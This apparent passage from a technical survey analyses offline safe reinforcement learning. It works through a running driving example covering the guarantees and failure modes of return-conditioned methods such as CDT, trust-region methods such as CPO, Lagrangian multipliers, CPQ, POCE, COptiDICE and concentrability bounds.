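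Their remedy, ESPER, sorts trajectories into groups so that a trajectory's group gives no information about chance events, then labels each trajectory with its group's average return and trains on those labels. On a scale where the best possible score is 1, this raised performance from 0.80 to 0.99 in the game Connect Four against a random opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) likewise separates what an agent controls from what it does not. Both works concern reward, so extending them to cost is an inference, but the gamble shows how it might work. Grouping by action would label every gamble (10, 18) and every safe action (4, 0), and a request for zero cost would then select the safe action. A learned grouping could still be wrong, and the labels would then partly reflect luck again.

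### When the target comes true

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove a guarantee for reward under three conditions:

1. **Return coverage.** From every starting state, at least a share $\alpha_f$ of the behaviour policy's episodes finish with exactly the target return.
2. **Near-determinism.** At each step, the reward and next state differ from a fixed function of the state and action with probability at most $\epsilon$.
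3. **Consistency.** The target falls at each step by exactly the reward received, as it does when CDT subtracts rewards from its running target.

Write $f(s_1)$ for the initial target, $J(\pi_f)$ for the expected return of the ideal conditioned policy, and $H$ for the number of steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)]-J(\pi_f)\le\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f}+2\right)H^2 .$$

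In a fully deterministic environment, $\epsilon$ is 0, so the policy does not fall short of any target the data cover. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly concludes that a related method, which repeats the learning process, converges to optimal policies in deterministic environments but can be suboptimal in stochastic ones.

Even a little randomness can make the bound too loose to be useful. For an episode of 200 steps and a target that 10% of recordings reach, $\epsilon$ must be no more than about one in 48,000 to guarantee a shortfall of at most 10. If one step in a thousand goes differently from expected, the bound is 480, which guarantees nothing because the maximum return is only 200. The policy may still do well, since the bound describes the worst case, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give small examples in which the shortfall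 really is that large.

In the simplest example, the only action gives a reward of 1 with probability $\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. A target return of 1 has coverage $\alpha_f=\epsilon$, and the policy's expected return falls short of it by $1-\epsilon$. This shortfall is large even when $\epsilon$ is small, because the target is reached only by a rare chance outcome.

In another example, the drivers use two actions equally often. One always gives a return of $1-\epsilon$, and the other gives 1 with probability $\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise, where $\epsilon$ is small. Conditioning on a return of 1 selects the second action every time, although its average return is only $\epsilon$. Here the user can fix the policy by conditioning on $1-\epsilon$ instead.

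Sometimes no target produces a good policy. Suppose a good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99, but the drivers chose it only 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time they chose a bad action, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.01. Half of the successful recordings come from each action, so a policy conditioned on success picks each action half the time. Its average reward is 0.5, compared with 0.99 for always choosing the good action, and conditioning on failure does even worse.

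The theorem does allow a random starting state. In the earlier example, a driving style looked safe in one episode out of ten because the starting position was favourable. If the policy can see the starting position, this kind of luck becomes a coverage problem, because no recording from an unfavourable start ends with zero violations.

Paster and colleagues point out that the standard benchmarks, such as simulated robots and Atari games, are deterministic or nearly so, which hides the luck problem. They list driving among the real-world tasks that are random, either inherently or because the agent sees only part of the situation. A good score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that conditioning on a cost target will work on a road.

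### From reward to cost

Bai and colleagues restate this theorem for a pair of targets. Their coverage $\alpha_F$ is the share of episodes that finish with exactly the target reward and exactly the target cost, and their near-determinism condition includes the cost at each step. With $F_C(s_1)$ for the initial cost target, $J_C$ for the policy's expected cost and $K$ for a constant, their result for cost is

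$$\mathbb{E}[F_C(s_1)]-J_C(\pi)\le K\,\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_F}+2\right)H^2 .$$

They interpret this as showing that the expected cost tracks its target. But the inequality as printed only limits how far the cost can fall below the target, not how far it can rise above it. Such a bound is useful for reward, where the aim is to prevent a shortfall, but safety requires an upper bound on cost. In the gamble, the left-hand side is $0-18=-18$, so the inequality holds even though the policy exceeds the threshold by 8.

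*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* does bound the error in both directions. In the simplest version of its result, with unlimited data and a perfect model,

$$\max\big(|J_R-R_1|,\;|J_C-C_1|\big)\le\frac{2MH^2\epsilon}{\eta}.$$

$R_1$ and $C_1$ are the initial targets, and $\eta$ is the density of recorded results at the pair $(R_1, C_1)$, a continuous counterpart of coverage. $M$ is the larger of 1 and the highest density the pair has from any point in an episode. As before, the error is zero if the environment is deterministic and grows as the target becomes rarer in the data.

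For a network trained on $n$ recordings, the full theorem adds an error for what the network cannot represent and a random error that is proportional to $H^2/\sqrt n$ and centred on zero. Because the random error is as likely to be positive as negative, we can infer that a user who sets the cost target exactly at $\kappa$ has roughly an even chance of getting a policy whose expected cost is above $\kappa$, even when all other errors are negligible. The excess may be small, but it is a reason to set the target somewhat below the threshold.

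Strictly, neither theorem covers the running example of the car, because its cost is a whole number of violations while its reward is continuous. Any exact pair of reward and cost therefore has probability zero, so Bai and colleagues' theorem does not apply. The pair also has no finite density, so the other theorem does not apply either.

In experiments, CDT's average cost can be well above or well below its target. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports tests in which CDT received a cost target of 20 and, as its reward target, the highest reward in the dataset. The average cost was about 45 for a four-legged robot running in a circle and 0.2 for a two-legged walking robot. The theorem does not show which assumption failed, but the dataset may have very little coverage of trajectories that combine the highest reward with a cost of 20.

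The same work treats the targets as dials to calibrate. It starts from a pair of targets known to be safe, tries others on the real system, and fits a statistical model of how the targets affect the actual reward and cost. It only tries pairs for which the model's upper estimate of the cost is within the threshold. With the same kind of trained policy, this cut the four-legged robot's cost from 2.23 to 0.77 times the threshold, while its normalised reward fell from 0.47 to 0.41. The calibrated policies met the threshold on all nine tasks, and uncalibrated CDT met it on seven. If the statistical model is right, the expected cost stays within the threshold throughout with high probability. This guarantee is absolute, but it depends on trials in the real environment, which a purely offline method does not have. (*Safe-CDT*, which also adjusts the targets in use, derives probabilistic safety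 bounds of its own.)

### Targets outside the data

Now suppose every recorded driver committed between 15 and 60 violations, and the threshold is 10. No recording has the target cost, so the formula for the ideal CDT divides zero by zero. The network still produces an action by extrapolating. It might drive more carefully than anyone in the data, or it might copy the driver with 15 violations. The training loss doesn't determine which, and the bounds above are infinite because coverage is zero.

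*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that actual performance follows the target return up to about the highest return in the dataset, and drops sharply for targets beyond it. The finding concerns return, but it seems likely that control also breaks down for cost targets below the lowest cost in the dataset. The consequences would be worse, because the policy may violate the constraint instead of only earning less reward.

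A pair of targets can also be rare or absent in the data even when each target is common on its own. Suppose that 200 recordings out of 1,000 reach the reward target, 200 reach the cost target, and only one reaches both. The factor $1/\alpha+2$ in the bound is 7 for either target alone and 1,002 for the pair. Bai and colleagues therefore warn that a high reward target with a low cost target is unreliable when safe, high-reward recordings are scarce. An unexpected violation partway through an episode can also leave remaining reward and cost targets that no driver achieved together from that state.

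Coverage of a target return is much harder to obtain than coverage of states and actions, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues show with a deterministic example. Drivers choose between two routes equally often. They take a rewarding step 10% of the time on the good route, for a reward of 1, and half the time on the poor route, for a reward of 0.5. A total of 3 requires three rewarding steps on the good route, with probability $0.1^3$, or six on the poor route, with probability $0.5^6$. Recordings with a total of 3 come from the poor route about 16 times as often as from the good one, so a policy conditioned on 3 takes the poor route.

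Only totals above $H/2$ reliably indicate the good route, and at most a fraction $10^{-H/2}$ of recordings have such a total. For 20-step episodes ($H = 20$), that is at most one recording in ten billion. A method that learns from individual steps can work out which route is better once it has enough examples of each step.

Even with adequate coverage, the guarantee improves slowly with more data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive an error bound for a trained model that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of recordings, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many recordings. They do not know whether a faster rate is possible.

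One of their experiments resembles a safety problem. A point moves around a plane, earning 1 per step inside a goal region and losing 1 per step inside a ring that surrounds it. The dataset is a random walk. A walk that reaches the goal usually spends longer in the ring than in the goal, so very few recordings have a positive return, and the return-conditioned methods never learned to achieve a positive return. They did well when the reward instead rose steadily towards the goal. The penalty for entering the ring was part of the reward here, but treating it as a separate cost would leave a similar shortage of recordings that reach the goal at low cost.

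### Why imitation of whole trajectories rarely stitches

Stitching, which joins parts of different trajectories, can sometimes produce a safe trajectory from a dataset that contains none. Suppose one driver commits 15 violations in the first half of a lap and none in the second, another does the reverse, and both pass through the same state at halfway. Each lap has a cost of 15, which is above the threshold of 10. A policy that followed the second driver to halfway and the first driver from there would have a cost of 0.

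Methods based on dynamic programming can find this lap, because they estimate the best result obtainable from each state and pass that estimate back to earlier states. CDT labels each step with the reward and cost that followed in the same recording, so a request for zero cost at the start matches nothing in its data.

More data of the same kind would not remove this limitation. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show this with a deterministic example that has two starting points, A and B. Drivers who start at A enter a junction half the time, and those who enter always take an exit with reward 0. Drivers who start at B always enter the junction and take an exit with reward 1. The best plan from A is to enter the junction and take the exit with reward 1. But no recording from A had a total reward of 1, so the data from A cover only a target of 0. A policy given that target enters the junction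 half the time and then takes the exit with reward 0, because its target is still 0. Raising the target to 1 at the junction would help a policy that uses only the current state. It might not help one that also uses the history, since no recording from A includes the exit with reward 1.

Their tests with trained networks are consistent with this. In a small navigation task, some recordings led from the start to the top of the map and others from the left side to the goal. A simple network that saw only the current state and a target return almost matched the dynamic programming methods, while a Decision Transformer failed completely. When the researchers added recordings that led from the start in a wrong direction, the simple network failed too. It had succeeded earlier by following the most common behaviour until it reached a state where conditioning on the target return led it to the goal.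 One of the two dynamic programming methods also struggled on the harder dataset. On a pen-handling task with only 25 human demonstrations, where there was little to stitch together, the return-conditioned methods did well and one dynamic programming method was highly unstable.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, trace the problem to the consistency condition. If the target starts at a return found in the data and then falls by exactly the reward received, the policy can do no better than the best single recording. Their method drops the condition and sets the target at each state to the highest return-to-go that the data support from there, so the policy can switch from one recording to a better one. They prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as any policy with consistent targets. A version that looks several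 steps ahead can reach the best policy that the data support.

This is difficult to apply to a cost limit. In the example of the two half-clean laps, no recording stays within the threshold from the start, so a search for the best one that does would succeed only from halfway on. Randomness makes it harder still, because the best recorded continuation from a state may have been lucky. A search for the lowest recorded cost would select the recordings in which luck made the gamble look safe.

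The alternative is to replace recorded totals with learned estimates of what is achievable from each state. *Safe Decision Transformer with Learning-based Constraints* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) does this by relabelling CDT's trajectories with learned value functions. This makes stitching possible, but it also reintroduces the estimates of future cost that CDT had avoided, which may be too low.

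## Trust regions and cautious cost estimates with fixed data

Unlike CDT, most competing methods estimate the future cost of the policy they are learning. Trust regions and cautious cost estimates limit the harm from errors in that estimate. Trust regions come from reinforcement learning with live data, where they have a proven bound on cost.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented CPO, a method that learns by trial and error under a cost limit. In each iteration, CPO runs the current policy $\pi_k$, uses the resulting trajectories to estimate which actions would be better, and makes a small change to get the next policy, $\pi_{k+1}$.

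The method works with discounted cost, in which a cost $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. Write $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected total. The cost advantage $A_c(s,a)$ is the extra cost to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi_k$, compared with following $\pi_k$ throughout. If the car would incur 4 more violations by driving as usual and 4.5 by accelerating now, accelerating has a cost advantage of 0.5. The reward advantage $A_r$ has the same definition with reward in place of cost. Each update solves

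$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\pi}\;&\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}[A_r(s,a)]\\
\text{subject to}\;&J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}[A_c(s,a)]\le\kappa,\\
&\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)[s]\big]\le\delta .
\end{aligned}$$

The first condition predicts the new policy's cost. The prediction is a surrogate because it evaluates the new policy's actions in the states that the old policy visits, even though new actions lead to new states. The second condition keeps the resulting error small. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much two distributions over actions differ and is zero when they are the same. The policies within the limit $\delta$ form the trust region.

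Achiam and colleagues prove that the solution satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le\kappa+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon_c$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ arises because small differences in action add up to change how often the policy visits each state, and the other because cost accumulates over the steps spent in those states.

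With ordinary settings the bound is too loose to be useful. For $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon_c=0.1$, the permitted excess over $\kappa$ is about 140. If no step costs more than 1, total discounted cost cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)=100$, so even a policy that incurs the maximum cost at every step satisfies the bound. Achiam and colleagues used $\gamma=0.995$ and $\delta=0.01$ in their experiments. With the same $\epsilon_c$, those settings permit an excess of about 563, although total discounted cost cannot exceed 200. Reducing the excess from 140 to 1 with the same $\epsilon_c$ would require a $\delta$ nearly 20,000 times smaller.

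The bound describes only the worst case, and in the experiments CPO's cost stayed close to the limit. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that provably respects the limit, but they expect its steps to be too small in practice.

The bound assumes that the update problem has a solution. It always has one if $\pi_k$ meets the limit, since $\pi_k$ itself satisfies both conditions. If $\pi_k$ is far above the limit, the trust region may contain no policy that meets the limit. CPO then takes a recovery step that only reduces cost, and the bound does not cover that step.

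It also assumes fresh data from $\pi_k$. Achiam and colleagues collected 50,000 or 100,000 steps for every update, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still describes CPO's surrogates as using samples only from the current policy. If an update produces a policy with a cost of 13 instead of 10, the increase shows up in the next batch of trajectories.

Finally, the proof assumes exact averages and an exact solution, but the program uses samples and approximations. Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin by increasing the cost of states from which a learned model predicts a violation soon. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) reports a similar gap for C-TRPO, a variant of CPO that builds the cost limit into the shape of the trust region. Its exact update would never violate the constraint if the first policy were safe, but nobody can compute it.

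### A trust region that cannot move

A learner with a fixed dataset can make the first update because the data came from the behaviour policy, which is the policy being updated. The second update would need trajectories from the policy that the first one produced, and none exist. From then on, the learner must estimate the cost of a policy that nobody has run.

Offline methods therefore tend to keep the trust region fixed around the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$. Keswani and colleagues describe the usual problem as maximising reward while keeping the expected cost at or below $\kappa$ and the divergence $D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$ at or below $\epsilon$.

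Suppose the recorded drivers braked before a certain bend 1% of the time. A KL limit of 0.01 in that state allows the new policy to brake up to about 2.7% of the time. If CPO then centers the next trust region on the new policy, the maximum rises to about 5.3%, and after roughly twenty such updates the policy could brake almost always. If the region stays centered on the recorded drivers' behavior, the policy can never brake more than about 2.7% of the time.

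*Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves a corresponding limit for reward. If the KL divergence from the behaviour policy is at most $\epsilon$ in every state, expected return can exceed the behaviour policy's by at most a constant times $\sqrt\epsilon$. The paper proposes letting the learned policy take any action that the behaviour policy sometimes takes, with no limit on how often the learned policy takes it. If the behaviour policy brakes 1% of the time in some state, the learned policy could then always brake there, even though its KL divergence from the behaviour policy would be 4.6.

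Their method moves the region step by step, weighting each recorded action by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. With exact value estimates, reward rises at every update until the policy is the best one possible with recorded actions. With estimation errors, they prove a limit on how much each update can reduce reward. They call this safe policy improvement, but their theorems do not cover cost, so a policy could satisfy them while becoming more dangerous. The method can also choose rare actions, whose costs must be estimated from little data. The estimated cost of always braking would depend on the 1% of recordings in which someone braked.

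### How closeness to unsafe drivers keeps cost high

An argument in the appendix of *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), the reward-only method on which CPO builds, can be adapted to bound how much switching from one policy to a nearby one can reduce cost. If $\alpha$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action distributions in any state, the policies can share random numbers so that, in any given state, they choose different actions with probability at most $\alpha$.

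1. Start two identical cars in the same state, one with the behaviour policy and one with the new policy, and let the same chance events happen to both. Until they choose different actions, they are in the same state and incur the same cost.
2. The probability that they have differed at least once by step $t$ is at most $1-(1-\alpha)^t$, which is at most $\alpha t$.
3. If the cost of each step is between 0 and 1, their expected costs at step $t$ therefore differ by at most $\alpha t$.
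4. Adding up the $T$ steps of an episode gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C(\tau)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[C(\tau)]\big|\le\alpha(1+2+\dots+T)=\frac{\alpha T(T+1)}{2}.$$

For $T=200$ and $\alpha=0.001$, the right-hand side is 20.1. If the recorded drivers average 40 violations, every policy in this region averages at least 19.9, so none can meet a threshold of 10. More data or a better cost estimate would not help, because the region contains no safe policy. (Without the simplification in step 2, the minimum is 21.2.)

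The calculation allows for the worst case, in which one different action changes the cost of every later step. If an action affects only the cost of its own step, the difference is at most $\alpha T=0.2$, and the cost cannot fall below 39.8.

The inequality also limits how much a policy can increase violations. If careful drivers average 5 violations, a policy with $\alpha=0.001$ averages at most 25.1. To guarantee at most 10, $\alpha$ must be no more than 0.00025, and a region that small could lower the reckless drivers' average by only 5. Closeness to the recorded drivers can therefore guarantee safety on its own only if those drivers are already safe.

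Trust regions used in practice are usually much larger. A KL limit of 0.01 in every state allows $\alpha$ to reach 0.07, and the inequality then permits a difference of 1,421 violations in an episode of 200 steps. At that size, the inequality neither rules out a safe policy nor guarantees one, so safety depends on the cost estimate.

*COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports 10,000 runs on randomly generated problems with a cost limit of 0.1. Staying close to the policy that generated the data helped the learned policies meet the limit when that policy's cost was 0.09, but made violations worse when its cost was 0.11.

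### How a biased estimate misdirects the multiplier

Many offline methods combine closeness with a Lagrange multiplier, the adjustable penalty weight $\lambda$ described earlier. After each policy update, the program changes it by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta(\hat C-\kappa)\big),$$

where $\hat C$ is the estimated cost of the current policy and $\eta$ is a step size. A positive $\lambda$ stops changing only when $\hat C=\kappa$. If the estimate has a constant bias $b$, so that $\hat C=C+b$, the true cost settles at $C=\kappa-b$. An underestimate of 3 therefore leads to a cost of 13 instead of 10, if some policy costs that much.

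Suppose the learner can choose only among the slow, brisk and fast driving policies from earlier, with rewards of 50, 70 and 90 and costs of 2, 8 and 12. With correct estimates, maximising $R-\lambda C$ selects the fast policy when $\lambda$ is below 4 and the slow one when it is above 4, but never the brisk one. The multiplier stays near 4, and the learner alternates between slow and fast. If it could pick one of these two at random before each episode, the best mixture would use the fast policy 80% of the time and the slow one 20%, with an average cost of exactly 10.

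| Error in every cost estimate | Policy that appears best | True cost | True reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | Fast in 80% of episodes, slow in 20% | 10 | 82 |
| 3 too low | Fast in every episode | 12 | 90 |
| 3 too high | Fast in 50%, slow in 50% | 7 | 70 |

In the second row, the fast policy appears to have a cost of 9, so $\lambda$ falls to 0 and the penalty disappears while the car is breaking the limit. If a larger overestimate makes even the slow policy appear to have a cost above 10, $\lambda$ keeps rising and the learner eventually ignores reward.

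The first row also shows that, even without bias, a program that keeps only its latest policy may end up with either the slow or the fast one. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes O3SRL, which produces a distribution over policies instead. O3SRL uses the current multiplier $\lambda$ to combine reward and cost into a single reward, passes the result to an ordinary offline learner, and adjusts $\lambda$ with a no-regret algorithm, whose average performance approaches that of the best fixed choice. A better rule for updating $\lambda$ does not correct errors in the cost estimate, however.

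A multiplier can also adjust too slowly even when the cost is accurate. Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a multiplier method that measured its cost on live data. On a task with a four-legged robot, the multiplier method roughly met the limit until the robot learned to run. Its cost then jumped because the penalty could not rise fast enough. CPO avoids this delay by recomputing its multipliers from scratch at every update.

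*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) names underestimated cost as a frequent cause of violations in multiplier methods that reuse old data. As a standard precaution, many programs train two reward estimates and use the smaller one. Doing the same for cost can worsen the underestimation because it selects the more optimistic estimate, so Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) avoid it in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

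### BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian

These two methods add a cost limit to existing offline learners. Both train critics, networks that estimate the future reward $Q_r(s,a)$ and the future cost $Q_c(s,a)$ of an action. The cost critic learns from the rule

$$Q_c(s,a)=c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[Q_c(s',a')],$$

where $s'$ is the next recorded state and $a'$ is the action that the learned policy would take there. When $a'$ is out-of-distribution, the rule passes the critic's guess about its cost back to earlier states.

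BCQ and BEAR both reduce this guessing. BCQ trains a generative model to propose actions like the recorded ones, then adjusts the proposals slightly towards higher reward. BEAR allows any action but penalises the policy for the distance between its actions and the recorded ones. The Lagrangian versions of both methods add a penalty of $\lambda$ times the estimated cost.

Keeping a policy close to unsafe recordings makes it harder to meet the cost limit, as with the tempting datasets described earlier. Xu and colleagues point out that deleting those recordings would also remove the highest rewards, some of which may have come from harmless stretches of driving.

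BEAR-Lagrangian has one multiplier for cost and another for distance from the data. Xu and colleagues found that the two multipliers took turns rising, each in response to its own constraint, until reward had little influence on the policy. BCQ-Lagrangian did better, but its results fluctuated during training. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) likewise attributes BCQ-Lagrangian's instability to the difficulty of tuning the multiplier. Xu and colleagues built both methods as baselines and prove nothing about the safety of either.

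### CPQ: treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

Xu and colleagues' own method is Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), which has no multiplier on cost. It works in three steps:

1. It trains the cost critic with an extra term that raises the estimated cost of out-of-distribution actions. A generative model of the recorded actions identifies the unfamiliar ones. The weight on the extra term stops increasing when their estimated cost reaches 1.5 times the limit.
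2. It trains the reward critic to count future reward only from actions whose estimated cost is within the limit. All other actions contribute 0.
3. It chooses the policy that maximises this restricted reward.

Suppose the car reaches a bend with a cost limit of 10. No car in the data ever cut across the verge, and an ordinary critic wrongly estimates a low cost for doing so.

| Action | In the data? | Estimated reward | Ordinary cost estimate | CPQ's cost estimate | Score in CPQ |
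|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Brake | Yes | 40 | 6 | 6 | 40 |
| Hold speed | Yes | 60 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Cut across the verge | No | 75 | 3 | 15 | 0 |

The ordinary estimates would favour driving onto the verge, whereas a policy trained with CPQ brakes. The policy also doesn't have to match the whole mixture of drivers, so it can copy the careful ones at one bend and the fast ones elsewhere.

But suppose the car is already out of control and even braking has an estimated cost of 12 violations. Every action then scores 0, so the formula does not rank an action with 12 violations above one with 30.

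The raised estimates can spread to recorded actions that resemble unfamiliar ones, and the generative model sometimes misclassifies a recorded action as unfamiliar. In early experiments, Xu and colleagues combined these estimates with a multiplier, which did not work well. This is the same overestimation problem as before, because the multiplier depends on the exact size of the estimate. CPQ's own rule checks only whether an estimate is above or below the limit, so it doesn't matter whether the verge has an estimated cost of 15 or 150. However, a recorded action near the limit can still end up on the wrong side of it.

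The first of CPQ's two theorems is that, with a large enough weight on the extra term, the estimated cost of every out-of-distribution action is at least the limit. The definition of out-of-distribution used here includes only actions that the behaviour policy takes with some positive probability, however small, so the theorem covers actions the policy rarely takes but not those it never takes.

The second theorem says that in the long run the *estimated* cost is at most the limit and the reward is close to that of the best safe policy. The cost result follows almost directly from the selection rule, provided that some action passes the test in every state. Xu and colleagues conclude that the policy will satisfy the constraint. With exact calculations, an estimate within the limit would imply a true cost within the limit, because the extra term only adds to the true cost. But a network trained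 on finite data has errors in both directions, and neither theorem guarantees that its estimate stays above the true cost. The bound on reward is also very loose, with a factor of $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^3$, or nearly four million for $\gamma=0.99$.

*LexiSafe* (2026) instead builds caution into the training loss by penalising underestimates of cost more than overestimates. If two equally common recorded actions have costs of 0 and 10, minimising the ordinary squared error gives an estimate of 5. Weighting underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates raises the estimate to 9.

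### POCE: switching between reward and cost

*POCE* (Guan, Shen and colleagues) also does without the multiplier. It checks the estimated cost before each policy update. If the cost is within the limit, the update increases reward and ignores cost; otherwise, it reduces cost and ignores reward. The method can enforce a limit on the cost of each step as well as on the total, which suits a task where a car may briefly exceed the speed limit but must never collide.

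The switch avoids tuning a multiplier and waiting for it to adjust, but it depends just as heavily on the cost estimate. If the cost limit is between 9 and 12, a policy with a true cost of 12 and an estimated cost of 9 gets an update that increases reward, even though it exceeds the limit. The program makes this mistake less likely by testing the highest estimated cost in a batch of data instead of the average.

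It also estimates cost cautiously. For a familiar action, it assumes that the costliest familiar action will follow. For an unfamiliar action, it uses the highest estimated cost among familiar actions in the same state. This rule is milder than CPQ's and less likely to distort nearby estimates, but it assumes that an unfamiliar action is no worse than the worst familiar one. If every recorded driver took a bend safely, with costs between 1 and 3, the estimated cost of driving straight into the barrier would be 3.

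Guan and colleagues prove that repeating this calculation leads to a single set of cost estimates. These lie between the values for the behaviour policy and those for the optimal policy restricted to the behaviour policy's actions, where "optimal" means highest-cost because the calculation maximises cost. Neither result bounds the true cost of the learned policy, which may take actions that the behaviour policy does not.

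### COptiDICE: reweighting the data

A different way to estimate a new policy's cost is to reweight whole recordings. Each trajectory's weight is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, which means multiplying one ratio per step. If every ratio is 1.05, the weight after 200 steps is about 17,000, so a handful of recordings can dominate the estimate. Lee and colleagues' method, COptiDICE, uses one ratio for each state and action instead:

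$$w(s,a)=\frac{\text{share of time the new policy spends on }(s,a)}{\text{share of the dataset that }(s,a)\text{ makes up}}.$$

The estimated cost is the average of $w(s,a)\,c(s,a)$ over the data. For example, suppose the recorded steps are of three kinds.

| Kind of step | Share of data | Violations per step | Weight | Share under new policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Moderate speed | 60% | 0 | 1.4 | 84% |
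| High speed | 30% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Cutting a corner | 10% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1% |

The recorded drivers average 0.08 violations per step, or 16 in an episode of 200 steps. The reweighted figure is 0.02 per step, or 4 per episode.

The method searches for the weights that give the highest reward within the cost limit, after subtracting a penalty for departing from the data. A further condition ensures that some policy could produce the shares of time these weights imply. For instance, a car can't spend more time leaving a bend without also spending more time entering it.

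For a given multiplier $\lambda$, the best weights have an exact formula. Let $e(s,a)$ be the advantage of an action after subtracting $\lambda$ times its cost, and let $\alpha$ now stand for the strength of the penalty for departing from the data. With a quadratic penalty, the formula is $w=\max(0,\,1+e/\alpha)$. An action with $e=0$ keeps a weight of 1, and an action with $e\le-\alpha$ gets 0. Lee and colleagues use a formula of this kind to combine the training of the critic, policy and multiplier into a single minimisation. They then obtain a policy by cloning the recorded actions in proportion to their weights.

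*Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Slater's condition to justify this step for the version without a cost limit. With a cost limit, the condition would require some policy within the data to have a cost strictly below the limit. If every such policy has a cost above the limit, the multiplier has no value to converge to.

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the simplest form of the method frequently exceeded the cost limit because the multiplier relied on a cost estimate that was often too low. COptiDICE therefore uses a deliberately high estimate, which it finds by searching for another reweighting of the same recordings that makes the cost as high as possible while staying within a chosen KL distance of the original data.

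Suppose 5% of steps contain a violation, or 10 per episode. Ignoring the condition on consistent shares, a KL distance of 0.01 allows that rate to rise to about 8.4%, or 17 violations. The method then adjusts the multiplier using 17 violations instead of 10. A policy meets a limit of 10 only if its ordinary estimate is about 5 or less.

The paper proves two propositions, one giving the formula for the weights and the other a practical way to compute the high cost estimate. Neither guarantees that the resulting policy is safe. CoinDICE, the method behind the high estimate, provides a statistical upper limit on cost, but only as the amount of data grows without bound and the KL distance shrinks in inverse proportion to it. COptiDICE simplifies that calculation and treats the distance as a setting to tune. The search can also reweight only recorded costs, so if no driver in the data crashed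 at a bend, no reweighting can include a crash there.

Cho and Sun (2024), in *Sparsity-based Safety Conservatism for Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning*, examined the simple version's errors on a random problem with 50 states and four actions. The largest errors tended to occur where data were sparse, even though those states and actions were in the dataset. They replaced the search with a direct penalty, multiplying the cost of each state-action pair by $1+\alpha/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of times the pair occurs and $\alpha$ is again an adjustable setting. With $\alpha=1$, the cost of an action recorded 100 times rises by 10%, and that of an action recorded four times by 50%. But multiplication can't raise a cost of 0, so a dangerous action that happened to cause no violation in four attempts keeps its recorded cost of 0.

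Some evidence suggests that cost estimates need not be very accurate. *Beyond Hard Constraints* reports that violations increased only slightly when its cost critic was trained for 20%, 50% or 80% of the usual steps. But that test used a different method, and a partly trained critic may have scattered errors that partly cancel, unlike the steady bias that pushes a multiplier the wrong way.

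## Theorems on how much data a safe policy needs

For several algorithms, researchers have proved bounds on the true cost of a policy learned from a finite dataset. The number of recorded steps these algorithms need depends heavily on coverage, which the theorems express as a single number. The proofs behind CPQ, POCE and COptiDICE do not give such bounds, and CDT has no safety theorem of its own.

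### Concentrability

Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time that a policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of such steps in the data. (Both shares count later steps for less, by the usual discount.) The concentrability coefficient of $\pi$ is the largest ratio between the two:

$$C^\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} .$$

If a policy spends 10% of its time braking at bends and such steps make up 2% of the data, the ratio for those steps is 5. For the behaviour policy, the ratio is 1 everywhere. If a policy takes an action that the data never contains in that state, the coefficient is infinite.

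The coefficient can grow very quickly with the length of the task. Suppose every recording passes ten junctions, each with two exits, and the drivers choose at random. A policy that always takes the correct exit makes the tenth correct turn in every episode. The drivers make it in one recording out of $2^{10}$, so the ratio for that last step is 1,024, and a dataset needs about 102,400 recordings to contain the step 100 times. With 20 junctions, the ratio would exceed a million. With ten junctions and drivers who chose correctly 90% of the time, it would be 2.9.

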